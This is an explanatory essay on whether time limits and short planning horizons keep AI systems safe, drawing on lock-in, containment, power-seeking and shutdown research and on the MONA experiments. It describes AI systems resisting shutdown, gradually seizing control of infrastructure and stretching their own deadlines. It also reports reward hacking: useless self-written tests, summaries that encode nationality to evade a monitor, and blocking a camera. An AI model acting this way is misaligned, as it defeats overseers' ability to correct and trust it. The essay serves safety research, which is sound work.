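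The result depends heavily on the design. With a 500-ton replicator, the paper's cautious upper limit, the fusion launch would take 11,400 years instead of six hours. The paper identifies its assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest. The fuel a rocket needs to stop grows exponentially as its engine becomes less efficient, and a 10% drop in thrust per unit of fuel would more than quadruple the launch mass. If large dust particles were ten times as common, even leaving our small group of galaxies would become difficult.

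An AI limited to an hour could at most write the plan or start the first machines. People would then have three decades to notice that someone was dismantling a planet and stop the project. After the launch, they would have little chance of stopping it, because they could not catch probes that had a head start and were travelling at 80% of the speed of light.

The probes could also keep to their original instructions. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a civilisation might send "police probes" just to stop anyone else from taking the universe, and that these might stay in place indefinitely. Each probe flies straight to its target instead of hopping from star to star, so at most two generations of colonies would separate the founders from their furthest descendants. The founders' aims would therefore have few chances to change.

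### Ways to make a result last

A settlement on Earth has to survive much more interference than a probe in empty space. Past regimes have usually failed to last; Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, ended after 12 years. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove most of the causes of such failures. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, so its argument doesn't require a superintelligence.

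Making the results last begins with keeping a record of what the founders wanted. Writing preserves only part of that, because nobody can ask a dead author about a new situation. A stored AI could answer such questions, and computers can protect it against small errors by keeping several copies and taking a majority vote on each bit. If each copy of a bit has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. A meteor that hits a data centre would destroy every copy there, so the founders would also spread the copies around the world.

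The institution must then keep following the record. If an AI goes on learning, its goals might gradually change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose that for difficult decisions, the institution start up a completely reset version of the original AI, whose goals have had no chance to drift, tell it what it needs to know and ask for its judgement. For routine work, the institution could frequently reset its AI systems to a well-tested state.

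This weakens the case that short runs prevent lasting power. The reset AIs would run only briefly, and that is why the old values would stay in force. Each AI could obey a strict run-time limit while the institution ruled for a million years, just as the January copies could set the river's quotas for a century.

Lastly, the institution must prevent others from disrupting it. If it already dominated the world's economy and armies, it could build far more loyal AIs than its opponents could, watch for attempts to build rival weapons or institutions, and stop dissenters from settling in space. The paper argues that this could work for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, unless aliens intervene. It expresses less confidence that an AI would keep its values than that it could store them or defend itself. It argues only that such an institution is feasible, not that people are likely to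 build one.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, adds ways people themselves could make values last. Leaders could hold power indefinitely if they never died, or design successors who shared their views if they did. A dictator might not need surveillance if every citizen had been designed to support the regime. Individuals could also alter their own minds so that no evidence would change a belief, which might appeal to religious zealots and political extremists.

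MacAskill also lists conditions that would reduce outside pressure for change. A world government would have no foreign rivals. A civilisation that had invented everything it could would face no new technologies that might upset its order. And if star systems were much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settled one first could keep it. Using the same kind of calculation as Armstrong and Sandberg, he expects that the energy needed to send spacecraft across our galaxy and to others would equal minutes or hours of sunlight.

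Immortality may matter less than it appears to. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years, apparently because most dictators lose power for other reasons. An immortal ruler would need the other mechanisms as well to stay in power.

Leaders could achieve permanent control in stages. In MacAskill's example, leaders who are secure for ten years use them to become secure for another twenty, and then for another forty. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. Suppose, for illustration, that the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in each period. If every period lasts ten years, their chance of surviving a thousand years is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. If the periods instead start at ten years and double each time, 17 of them cover 1.3 million years, and the chance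 of surviving them all is 0.9¹⁷, or about 17%. The argument depends on whether leaders can keep doubling the time for which they are secure, and no regime has yet shown that they can.

Holden Karnofsky used the idea of lock-in to argue that this could be humanity's most important century. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called it one of the weakest points of his case, described his treatment of it as hand-wavy, and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* is much more thorough, but it still reasons about machines that nobody has built. MacAskill is confident that the events he describes are likely enough to matter, but not that they will happen.

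Most of these mechanisms need some AI to keep running. The constitution MacAskill imagines needs AIs to interpret it, enforce it and watch for people building disloyal AIs. A run-time limit on every AI in the country would shut down the AIs doing this work. But if the limit applied to only one AI, that AI could still design such an institution within its hour and leave others to operate it. Altered minds and star systems that nobody can conquer, however, could preserve a result with no AI running.

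### What slows an AI down

The calculation of 250 years in an hour assumes that the copies can split the work perfectly, which they rarely can. Suppose 1% of those 500,000 person-hours must be done one step at a time. That is 5,000 hours of thought, which takes 100 hours at 50 times human speed. The remaining 99% still takes 10,000 copies about an hour, so the whole job takes 101 hours, or more than four days. Using a million copies would save less than an hour. Programmers call this limit Amdahl's law.

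Machines outside the computer cause longer delays. Faster thinking doesn't make concrete set any sooner. If the engineers need to know how the riverbed responds to a dry summer, they must wait for one or trust a simulation. A simulation can replace many experiments, but only where earlier measurements have shown that it is accurate, and those measurements took time too. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury includes the same kind of delay. Their machines don't need wages or permission, but the first new collectors still take five years.

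Institutions are slow for other reasons. Parliaments hold hearings, and courts hear appeals from farmers who would lose their land. Lasting political control might need agreement among many governments. In the strongest version of their claim, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution. They think that agreement would be a much greater obstacle than paying for the institution. They also don't claim that stable institutions would be possible as soon as someone invents AGI, since engineers might need more time to make its behaviour stable.

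Under this view, an hour of AI work would usually produce a proposal, and people would take years to act on it. This seems right for dams, constitutions and most other things people have to build or agree to. The delay makes the binding version of the river case less alarming than it first appears, as long as parliament can still repeal the law while engineers are surveying the valley.

The delay is a weaker answer to the argument about lock-in, which doesn't depend on anything happening within an hour. MacAskill expects the relevant changes to come over years or decades, and people could spend that time carrying out a bad plan. They can stop partway through thirty years of construction only if somebody keeps checking the plan and has the power to abandon it. By the tenth year, the contractors, the banks and the towns that expect cheap water will all have reasons to carry on.

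Governments can also choose to remove their own delays, though not physical ones such as the time concrete takes to set. If a rival country lets an AI approve its dams in a day, legislators may start to see their own hearings as dispensable.

None of these delays helps against an action that takes only a moment. If the AI controls existing dams, it can open every sluice at once, and the water will reach the lower towns before parliament can meet.

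## What has been proved about running time and planning horizon

If the power switch works, the river AI will stop after its hour. Proving that it will do no harm is much harder, and according to one well-known argument, no general method could prove this.

### Programs that stop and programs that harm

The argument builds on the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether a given computer program, run on a given input, will ever finish. Watching the program doesn't settle the question, because one that has run for a year may finish tomorrow. Suppose a checker always answered correctly. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on that program's own code, then loops forever if the checker predicts it will stop and stops if the checker predicts it will loop forever. The checker is wrong about this program, so no checker can be right about every program. Alan Turing and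 Alonzo Church independently proved in 1936 that the problem has no general solution.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) extends this result from stopping to harm. Suppose a harm checker could take any program and its input and correctly report whether running it would harm people. For any program T, we could write another program, HaltHarm, that runs T in isolation and then, if T finishes, runs a routine that harms people. HaltHarm harms people exactly when T halts, so the checker could be used to solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so no such checker can exist.

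They also assume that a superintelligence could run any program and has at least one harmful action available. They argue from these assumptions that nobody can build a control system that blocks a superintelligence whenever it would do harm and otherwise lets it act.

A limit on the number of steps avoids the halting problem. If every program must stop after a million steps, running one in isolation for that many steps shows whether it finishes on its own before the limit. The proof about harm no longer applies, because it relied on programs that might run forever.

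But the limit doesn't make HaltHarm safe. If T finishes after ten steps, the harmful routine runs next and the whole program stops well before the deadline. The harmful programs in this proof are the ones that stop, because a copy of HaltHarm that runs T forever never reaches the harmful routine.

An isolated test run of the river AI would have a similar weakness. Within an hour, Parliament could learn exactly which plan the AI produces from a given set of maps and treaties, but not whether the dams in that plan will crack in forty years. That depends on the rock, the weather and the people who maintain the dams, and capping the AI's steps doesn't make those easier to predict.

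The main objection to the theorem is that nobody needs to judge every possible program. Anyone who reads a program that prints "yes" and stops can see that it is harmless. The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but people can still choose one design and prove things about it. Engineers already do this, which is called formal verification, for safety-critical software such as train scheduling.

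Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection and answer that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs. A machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, they argue, must be written in a general programming language and take the state of the world as its input. This is a good reason to expect that verifying a superintelligence would be very difficult, but it isn't part of the theorem. People can write a provably safe program in a general language, and the builders decide which program to write.

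The theorem's definition of containment is also very demanding, since the control system must never block a harmless program. The theorem does not rule out a cautious system that blocks every program it can't prove safe, although such a system would block many harmless ones. Parliament would probably accept that if the alternative were no inspection.

Alfonseca and colleagues also appeal to Rice's theorem, which they say makes every non-trivial property of a Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer) undecidable. But the theorem covers only what a program computes, not how long it takes. It is easy, at least in principle, to check whether a program uses more than a million steps. So computability theory gives no reason to doubt that people could enforce a limit on run time or compute, though it gives some reason to doubt that they could prove in general that what happens within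 the limit is harmless.

### When seeking power is worth the time

A short planning horizon is supposed to help in another way, by removing the AI's motive to seek power. A small calculation, using numbers invented for illustration, shows when this works.

An AI earns 1 unit of reward for each step it spends on its task. It could instead spend k steps gaining power, during which it earns nothing, and then earn r units per step because it has more resources. The AI counts only the next T steps. If it sticks to its task, it earns T. If it seeks power, it earns r(T − k). Seeking power is the better choice when

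r(T − k) > T, which is the same as T > rk/(r − 1).

With r = 3 and k = 10, the threshold is 15 steps. An AI that looks 14 steps ahead would earn 14 from its task and 12 by seeking power, so it sticks to its task. If it looked 16 steps ahead, it would earn more by seeking power (18) than from its task (16).

| Steps needed to gain power (k) | Reward per step with power (r) | Power pays if the horizon is longer than |
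|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 110 steps |
| 10 | 3 | 15 steps |
| 10 | 100 | 10.1 steps |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 steps |

The last row is the worrying one because a more capable AI may need less time to gain power, and if it can do so in a single step, even a horizon of two steps is too long. A horizon that was safe for last year's system may therefore be unsafe for this year's. Whoever sets the horizon needs to know how fast the AI could gain power, which is hard to measure without letting it try.

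Uncertainty can also raise the threshold. Suppose the attempt succeeds only half the time, and the AI earns nothing if it fails. With r = 3 and k = 10, the threshold rises from 15 steps to 30. If the chance of success is one in three or lower, the AI never gains by seeking power, however far ahead it looks. Ordinary security, such as locks and alarms, therefore supports a short horizon, because anything that makes an attempt slower or less likely to succeed raises the threshold.

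A discount factor protects less reliably than a fixed horizon. With a discount factor γ and no cut-off, an AI gains by seeking power when γᵏr > 1, where k is the number of steps a takeover needs and r is the reward for it. With r = 3 and k = 10, that happens once γ exceeds about 0.896. For the same k, a strict discount factor of 0.5 would remove the incentive until r passed 1,024, but a large enough reward can overcome any discount factor above zero. Under a fixed horizon of ten steps or fewer, a takeover that needs ten steps is worthless to the AI whatever the reward.

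An AI can also seize power gradually. Suppose it plans 14 steps ahead, acts, and then plans 14 steps ahead again. It would never begin the ten-step grab for a threefold gain. But suppose it can also spend one step raising its earnings per step by 20%, perhaps by taking over one more pumping station. By the same formula, this is worthwhile if the horizon is longer than 6 steps, so the AI does it repeatedly. After ten rounds, it earns more than six times as much per step as it did at the start. Each round was worthwhile within the 14-step horizon, so the AI never needed a long-term plan.

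Carlsmith points out that a myopic AI may also give power up. In the example, an AI that already has power expects 3 × 14 = 42 units over its horizon, so it would hand over control of the river in exchange for 50 units now. An AI that looked a thousand steps ahead would refuse. This could be very useful to overseers, who might regain control by offering a small reward, but it would be just as useful to a criminal or to another AI with a longer horizon.

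### Indifference to the future is not restraint

The same AI may do serious damage without seeking any power. Suppose it can skip the inspection of a dam. This saves it 0.1 units now, but from step 20 onwards the dam leaks and the region loses 1 unit at every step. With a horizon of 14 steps, the AI counts the saving and none of the loss, so it skips the inspection.

A longer horizon would make the AI inspect the dam, but it would also bring back the motive to take over. An AI that looks 20 steps ahead weighs a loss of one unit against a saving of 0.1, so it inspects the dam. But 20 steps is also long enough to make a threefold gain in power worth ten steps of work. The AI protects the dam only if its horizon is at least 20 steps and lacks the motive to take over only if its horizon is 15 steps or fewer, so no horizon achieves both.

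The designers could put the dam's condition directly into the reward, so that the AI loses points as soon as it skips the inspection. That would work for dams, because engineers already know that dams need inspections. But this approach requires people to predict the long-term effects and convert them into immediate rewards, and they will miss some.

### How often power is useful

The toy calculation assumes that power triples the AI's reward. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask more generally for how many possible goals power would be useful. They study *Markov decision processes*, mathematical models in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. In each state, the agent picks an action, which determines the next state or the probability of each possible next state. Each state has a reward.

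They define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do, on average, across many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V(s, γ) is the largest discounted total reward the agent can get from state s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer change. The factor in front keeps the number from growing just because the agent counts more steps.

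Suppose every state gets a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state can only stay there, so the power of that state is 1/2, the average of one random number. If an agent can move to either of two states and stay in the one it prefers, the power of its current state is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. Both values are the same for every discount factor between 0 and 1, so on this measure a choice one step away is worth as much to a short-sighted agent as to a patient one.

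Turner and colleagues then consider a fork where the left branch leads to some options and the right branch leads to a copy of those options plus more. They take a reward function and shuffle which state gets which reward, in every possible way. For any discount factor from 0 to 1, at least as many shuffles favour right as left. For any factor strictly between 0 and 1, there are reward functions for which more shuffles favour right than left.

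At γ = 0 the agent looks only at the next state. Turner and colleagues observe that if all rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, left and right are then equally likely to be best.

A simpler fork gives an idea of how quickly the tie breaks. Suppose going left brings one random reward and then another, while going right brings one random reward and then the better of two. If all the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that right is better works out at

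1/2 + γ/6 − γ²/20.

This is 50% at γ = 0, 51.6% at γ = 0.1 and 61.7% at γ = 1. Heavy discounting makes the preference for more options very weak, but it disappears only when the agent ignores everything beyond the next step.

The paper's best-known result concerns shutdown and applies only at γ = 1, where the agent maximises its average reward over an endless run. Turner and colleagues prove that for most reward functions ("most" in the same shuffling sense), the best policy doesn't end in any one particular resting state, such as shutdown, when several others are available. In the video game Pac-Man, an agent with an arbitrary reward function would usually avoid the ghosts, because death leads to a single final screen and survival leads to thousands of other possibilities.

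They conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 would also tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they don't prove it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) also notes that their explanation of shutdown-avoidance relies on a result that assumes no discounting. This matters for time limits because the proof about shutdown describes an AI that cares about an endless future. Parliament could accept the proof and still hope that an AI with a one-hour horizon would behave differently.

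Another objection in the same critique is that knowing what happens under most shuffles of an agent's values does little to help us predict how that agent will behave, because designers don't pick reward functions by shuffling. Turner and colleagues partly agree. They write that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, that trained systems are rarely optimal, and that their results don't mathematically prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. But they think it may still be hard to find rewards that avoid the problem.

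### The clock and the off switch

A run-time limit is a shutdown that everyone expects. People may also need to stop an AI before the limit, and a short planning horizon helps much less with that.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a theorem by Elliott Thornley about an agent that can prevent someone from pressing its shutdown button, leave the button alone, or press it. Thornley assumes that the agent has consistent preferences, plans by working backwards from what it expects to choose later, and cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Under these conditions, the agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects from staying on, and will reliably press the button itself if it prefers what it expects from being off. It has no reason to interfere only if it is indifferent between the two.

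A planning horizon can produce this indifference, but only at the horizon's end. Suppose the river AI starts at noon and gives no weight to anything after one o'clock. It loses nothing if the official cuts the power at one, so it has no reason to resist, which makes the scheduled shutdown easier to enforce. But if something alarms the official and he tries to shut the AI down at twenty past twelve, it stands to lose two thirds of the time it cares about and so still has a reason to resist.

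The more patient an AI is, the more it would give up to keep running. An agent with discount factor γ that earns 1 unit per step and would otherwise shut down now values the rest of an endless run at γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 units if γ is 0.9 and 99 units if γ is 0.99. Training an AI to give more weight to the future, perhaps so that it looks after dams properly, also increases how much it would give up to keep running.

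Thorstad doubts that Thornley's theorem supports fears of catastrophe without further assumptions. A human request to stop is evidence that something has gone wrong, so an AI may conclude that continuing would be worse by its own standards. An AI that respects human wishes would also prefer to obey such a request. Thorstad compares this to his dog, which would rather eat the disgusting thing it has found but drops it when he tells it to.

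His point about evidence works better for emergencies than for time limits. The official would cut the power at one o'clock even if everything were going perfectly, so the AI learns nothing about its plan from the shutdown. The point about respect still applies if training has produced that respect.

Thorstad also examines a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that depends directly on how patient the agent is. The agent reaches a situation it never met in training, where it can either shut down or move on to other states, including one it can keep returning to. For any reward function that makes shutdown the best choice, consider a second one that swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for the state the agent can revisit. Under the second function, shutdown is no longer best if the discount factor is high enough, because the agent can collect the larger reward repeatedly.

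If training is equally likely to produce either version of the reward, and the agent can revisit many states, most of the goals it might have learned give it a reason to stay on. Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. He argues that a system that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. This seems right for situations that resemble training. A scheduled shutdown after a superintelligent AI has rewritten a country's water law may not resemble anything in training, but even then the assumption of equal likelihood would need some defence.

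Another approach is to make an AI indifferent to how long it runs without making it short-sighted. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who train agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. An agent collects coins in a small grid world and can press a button that lengthens the game, in one example from two steps to five. An ordinary agent presses the button to collect more coins. The specially trained agent picks each length about half the time and then collects as many coins as it can in that time.

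Such an agent can plan all the way to the end of its run, so its training doesn't make it careless about dams, as a short horizon does. Thorstad objects that it performs much worse as a result. It would still choose the short game half the time if the long one contained thousands more coins. An agent that extends half of its runs also doesn't obey a strict time limit, so the official would still need a switch that the AI can't reach.

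### A myopic AI in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) gives the most complete design for an AI with no ambitions beyond its episode. The computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. The AI prints text on a screen, and the operator types back text and a reward between 0 and 1. The AI tries to maximise only the current episode's rewards. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the AI gets zero reward for any remaining steps.

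The AI cannot affect the outside world until the operator walks out, and by then all the rewards for that episode are fixed. Taking over the world would therefore come too late to earn the AI anything. This protection comes from the door, since the design's time limit only ensures that each episode ends.

This argument assumes that the AI understands its situation correctly. Cohen and colleagues worry that it might learn a subtly different picture, in which its reward is whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the AI's experience fits both pictures equally well. An AI that learned the second picture could try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the memory.

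Their solution is to penalise models of the world for the memory they use during an episode, so that the AI favours those that need little. A model that keeps track of the outside world while the door is shut should need more memory than one that treats the outside as frozen until the door opens. They prove that as the penalty becomes more severe, the probability approaches 1 that the AI will, from some episode onwards, always plan with a harmless model, meaning one in which its rewards don't depend on any outside events caused by its actions during the episode.

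The proof assumes that the true description of the world is among those the AI considers, that accurate but dangerous models need more memory than the true one, that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that the room does not leak. Cohen and colleagues give some evidence for the memory assumption from successful game-playing agents, whose memory use grew with the size of their environment, but they present it only as a proof of concept.

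The theorem also covers only what happens eventually, not how many episodes that takes or what the AI might do before then. Cohen and colleagues describe the algorithm as "not remotely tractable", because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. They hope designers of practical systems could borrow its features.

If everything works, the AI has no reason to seek power outside the room or to care what people do with its answers. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it would try to be convincing, and that its answers would be correct only as far as the operator can tell right from wrong ones. They don't consider this dangerous, because people can find the fault later and return with better questions, or ask the AI for the best argument against its own proposal. That seems reasonable for a proposed experiment. But if the operator leaves the room with a plan for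 a dam and parliament has it built, people may not find the fault until the dam fails.

### How a short horizon can stretch

The worry about the computer's memory is an example of a wider problem that Carlsmith also discusses, which is that the AI may be able to delay the event that ends its horizon. If its episode ends when a clock reads one o'clock, and it can stop the clock, it can make the episode last as long as it likes. An AI that seemed to care only about what happens before one o'clock would then have a reason to seek enough power to keep the clock from reaching that time.

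Carlsmith raises a similar difficulty about what counts as receiving a reward. Suppose an AI cares only about its reward for Tuesday. If it cares about the number that the operator enters on Tuesday evening, it has no reason to plan past that evening. But it may instead care that Tuesday's number stays high and that nobody ever edits it. Its planning horizon then has no end, even though its goal concerns only Tuesday's reward, because it has a reason to guard the record for as long as anyone might change it.

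As with the two goals about gold coins, training might not distinguish between these, at least if nobody edited old rewards during it. Designers could sometimes edit the records after an episode, but the training algorithm might learn from the edited numbers. I would worry less about this for a system that knows little about how its rewards are stored, and more for a superintelligent one.

### Planning briefly and stopping on time

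In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman gives three reasons why an agent that looks only N steps ahead could be easier to oversee. The agent won't start projects that pay off only after more than N steps, so people have less to look for when they try to understand its actions. Mistakes in its reward function about the far future matter less, because it doesn't act on them. And if people had to fight the agent, they could exploit its failure to prepare for anything beyond its horizon.

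These advantages are real, but they concern what the agent pursues. The agent could still take over pumping stations one at a time, or neglect a dam, for the reasons in the examples above.

Holtman treats stopping separately. He specifies another agent that stops automatically after a set number of steps, when someone presses an emergency button, or when a measure of its power gets too high. This agent plans in an imagined world where these mechanisms don't stop it, then takes the planned actions in the real world. Because the button has no effect on the agent in the imagined world, the agent gains nothing directly by preventing someone from pressing it.

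Holtman describes two ways this could still fail. The agent might find that threatening people is an effective way to achieve its goal. If the imagined people resist threats more when they can reach the button, the agent may block their access to it first. It might also damage the mechanism by accident, through a mistake in its model or random exploration. Holtman concludes that no technique can provably reduce these risks to zero, and he recommends several independent layers of protection.

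An agent that ignores its deadline can also leave work half done. Suppose the river AI plans to empty a reservoir in its first hour, repair the dam in the second and refill the reservoir in the third. This is an excellent plan in the imagined world, but the official actually cuts the power after one hour, leaving the region with an empty reservoir. Parliament could avoid this by telling the AI about the deadline and letting it plan accordingly, but that creates a different problem.

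### Taking more risks near the end

An agent that knows its run is about to end may take risks that it would otherwise avoid. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study agents that have a budget and must stop if it runs out. Rewards add to the budget and losses reduce it, but the agent can never lose more than it has. Economists call this *limited liability*. When a company with limited liability goes bankrupt, its owner loses the company and its creditors bear the remaining losses.

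The running example is an AI assistant talking to a person with limited patience. The budget is the person's satisfaction so far. A satisfied reaction adds 10 points and a neutral one adds 1, while a dissatisfied reaction subtracts 20 and a very dissatisfied one subtracts 100. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer, or give an extreme (deeply detailed) one.

| Action | Possible reactions | Average if all losses count | Average with one round left and a budget of 10 |
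|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | certainly neutral | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% satisfied, 10% dissatisfied | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 95% satisfied, 5% very dissatisfied | 4.5 | 9 |

If all losses count, the moderate answer is best. But with one round left and 10 points in its budget, the assistant can lose only 10 points, whether the person is dissatisfied or furious. It therefore chooses the extreme answer, which is more likely to succeed. It would still prefer that answer with a larger budget, until the budget reached 50 points.

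Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. An agent with a small enough budget takes more risks when it is close enough to its horizon. With a small budget and a long horizon, it tends to become cautious, because it would lose many future rewards if it ran out. With a large enough budget, it chooses the action with the highest average reward. A short horizon is therefore not enough to make an agent reckless, because its budget must also be small.

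These results assume that the agent has a single budget, knows the probability of every outcome and plans perfectly, all of which Jarne Ornia and colleagues list as limitations. Real systems may behave differently, and a run-time limit isn't quite the same as running out of money. But a deadline can also keep losses from counting against the agent. If the river AI will be off before the dams fail, and its reward depends only on what happens while it is on, it has limited liability for everything afterwards, however large its budget.

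One remedy is to make the agent look further ahead. In one simulated problem, the agent stopped choosing a risky action once its horizon reached somewhere between 100 and 200 steps. This remedy fits poorly with a time limit, because a longer horizon also brings back the motive to seek power.

A bigger penalty doesn't solve the problem. If the penalty for a very dissatisfied reaction rose from 100 points to 1,000, the assistant would still lose only the 10 points in its budget and would still give the extreme answer. Jarne Ornia and colleagues find that the designers must instead offer a reward for a safer action, one that can't lead to the bad outcome, and such an action may not exist. Parliament would face the same difficulty if it threatened the river AI with a huge penalty for a dam that collapses in forty years, because the AI would have been off for almost all of that time and nobody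 could collect the penalty.

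## Experiments that shorten planning or thinking

The proofs about short horizons describe idealised agents, while experiments use systems that people can actually train, although these are far weaker than the river AI would be. Some researchers have trained systems to look less far ahead, which stopped them from cheating in small tests. Others have varied how long a system reasons before it answers, with much more mixed results.

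### Approval in place of later reward

A sluice controller with a one-day horizon would skip a dam inspection to save a little effort, because the dam won't leak for weeks. One remedy is to have an engineer lower the score of any action that seems likely to cause trouble later. The controller still optimizes only today's score, but that score now includes the engineer's judgment of later effects.

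A team at Google DeepMind turned this idea into a training method in *MONA*, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an agent to maximise the discounted sum of present and later rewards. Under MONA, each action earns only

r₁ + A

where r₁ is the immediate reward and A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer must base this on whether the action looks sensible, not on what happens afterwards.

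MONA targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want, using at least two steps that don't work alone. Ordinary training reinforces the first step because of the reward that arrives later, but MONA gives it no credit for that reward. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the hack, as long as the first step doesn't look especially useful.

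### Three small tests

In one programming experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a problem, then a program that had to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the test cases for correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write test cases that were correct but useless. When the problem was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its program then returned the list unchanged and passed all ten tests. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten training runs of each kind, the ordinarily trained agents earned higher measured rewards, but the MONA agents' programs did better on high-quality tests that the agents hadn't written.

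Gemini already solved such problems well, so the team had to handicap it to get this result. They told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution, which left room for improvement during training. The team believes this handicap subtly affected what the agents learned.

Another test used invented loan applications. The agent first summarised each application, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the summary. In the invented data, the right answer was always yes for Welsh applicants and no for English ones, while the applicants' finances gave the right answer only 70% of the time. An agent earned 1 point for a right answer and lost 1 for a wrong one, so without using nationality it could average at most

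0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4 points.

The ordinary agent beat this score, even though a monitor checking its summaries for references to nationality found almost none. The agent had learned to signal nationality through tone. In one example, it wrote favourably about the finances of a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. For an English teacher with identical figures, it warned of "very little disposable income".

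The MONA agent scored roughly 0.4. When the team changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed almost the same.

The monitor may not have taught the ordinary agent to hide anything. In one experiment, the team accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the agent earned points for mentioning nationality, but it still sent the signal through tone. The team thinks the model tended to avoid the subject before this training began.

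The hidden signal is a problem for plans that rely on many short runs. The agent couldn't see the original application when it made the decision, but in an earlier step it had passed on the information in innocent-looking text. If training rewarded the January copies for their combined results over many years, they could learn to leave hints for next January's copy in the wording of their reports, even while each copy obeyed its own run-time limit.

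The last test took place on a four-by-four grid, where an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 points per move. The designers wanted it to push in only one box, so a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. But the agent could block the camera with a box and then score with both boxes. An agent that looked one step ahead and was guided by an overseer's approval pushed in one box, as intended. Agents that looked further ahead blocked the camera more often.

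The team also made the camera harder to block, so that the agent needed two or three boxes instead of one. Because cheating then took more steps, the team could use a longer horizon without the agent cheating, as the calculation about power-seeking would predict. But the team could measure how long the cheat took because it had designed the cheat, and nobody could do this in advance for a superintelligent AI.

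Agents don't always learn the long-term trick under ordinary training. The team built another test in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and expected ordinary training to teach them to share the wins at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating, including encoding their price limits in the size of their first bids, but ended up bidding normally. The team suspects a problem with the training set-up and left this test out of its main results.

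### How good the overseer has to be

In the grid test, the overseer's approval came from a program that already knew how to play the game as intended, and no one has such a program for running a river. The team added random errors to the approval and found that agents could still do well without cheating, but they needed a longer horizon.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried a more realistic kind of approval. He trained two simple statistical models on examples to predict the chance of good behaviour and the chance of cheating, and used the difference between the two as the approval. The table compares the best of these runs with the original results.

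| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

With learned approval, the agent didn't cheat, but it usually failed to do anything useful. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. The run was also short, with 1,536 training steps compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most settings only once. The figures in the first two rows confirm the original analysis, but they come from data that Google DeepMind released, not from an independent repeat of the experiment.

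The cheating came back when approval was based on results instead of predictions, even though results would seem the safer basis. In the loan test, the DeepMind team had a fixed copy of the model read each summary and make the decision, then used the score for that decision as the approval. The agent learned to write gloomy summaries for English applicants, which led the fixed copy to reject those applicants.

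This makes the method awkward for a government, which would naturally want to judge the AI's water plans by how they turn out. If parliament trained the AI on those judgements, the AI would again earn reward for long-term effects, including those it achieved in ways nobody understood. To keep the horizon short, parliament would have to judge each action by whether engineers thought it was a good idea at the time.

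### What the agent gives up

An agent that learns only from actions its overseer approves of will miss some excellent ones. The team's example is a move by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, in the 2016 match it won against Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players, who understood how good it was only after the game. An overseer would probably not have approved it in training. A superintelligent AI might find a similarly strange solution to the river dispute, and parliament would miss out on it for the same reason.

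The loss may be smaller than it sounds, because people can often recognise a good idea that they would never have had. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the example of a programmer who sees that a test covers an important case but wouldn't have thought of writing it. The MONA paper also proves that if the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do from each position, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as that expert. The agent could therefore become better than people, although probably not as good as one with unlimited foresight and a flawless reward.

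The team advises developers of today's systems to watch for cheating and correct it instead of using MONA. It developed MONA for later systems whose mistakes people can no longer detect.

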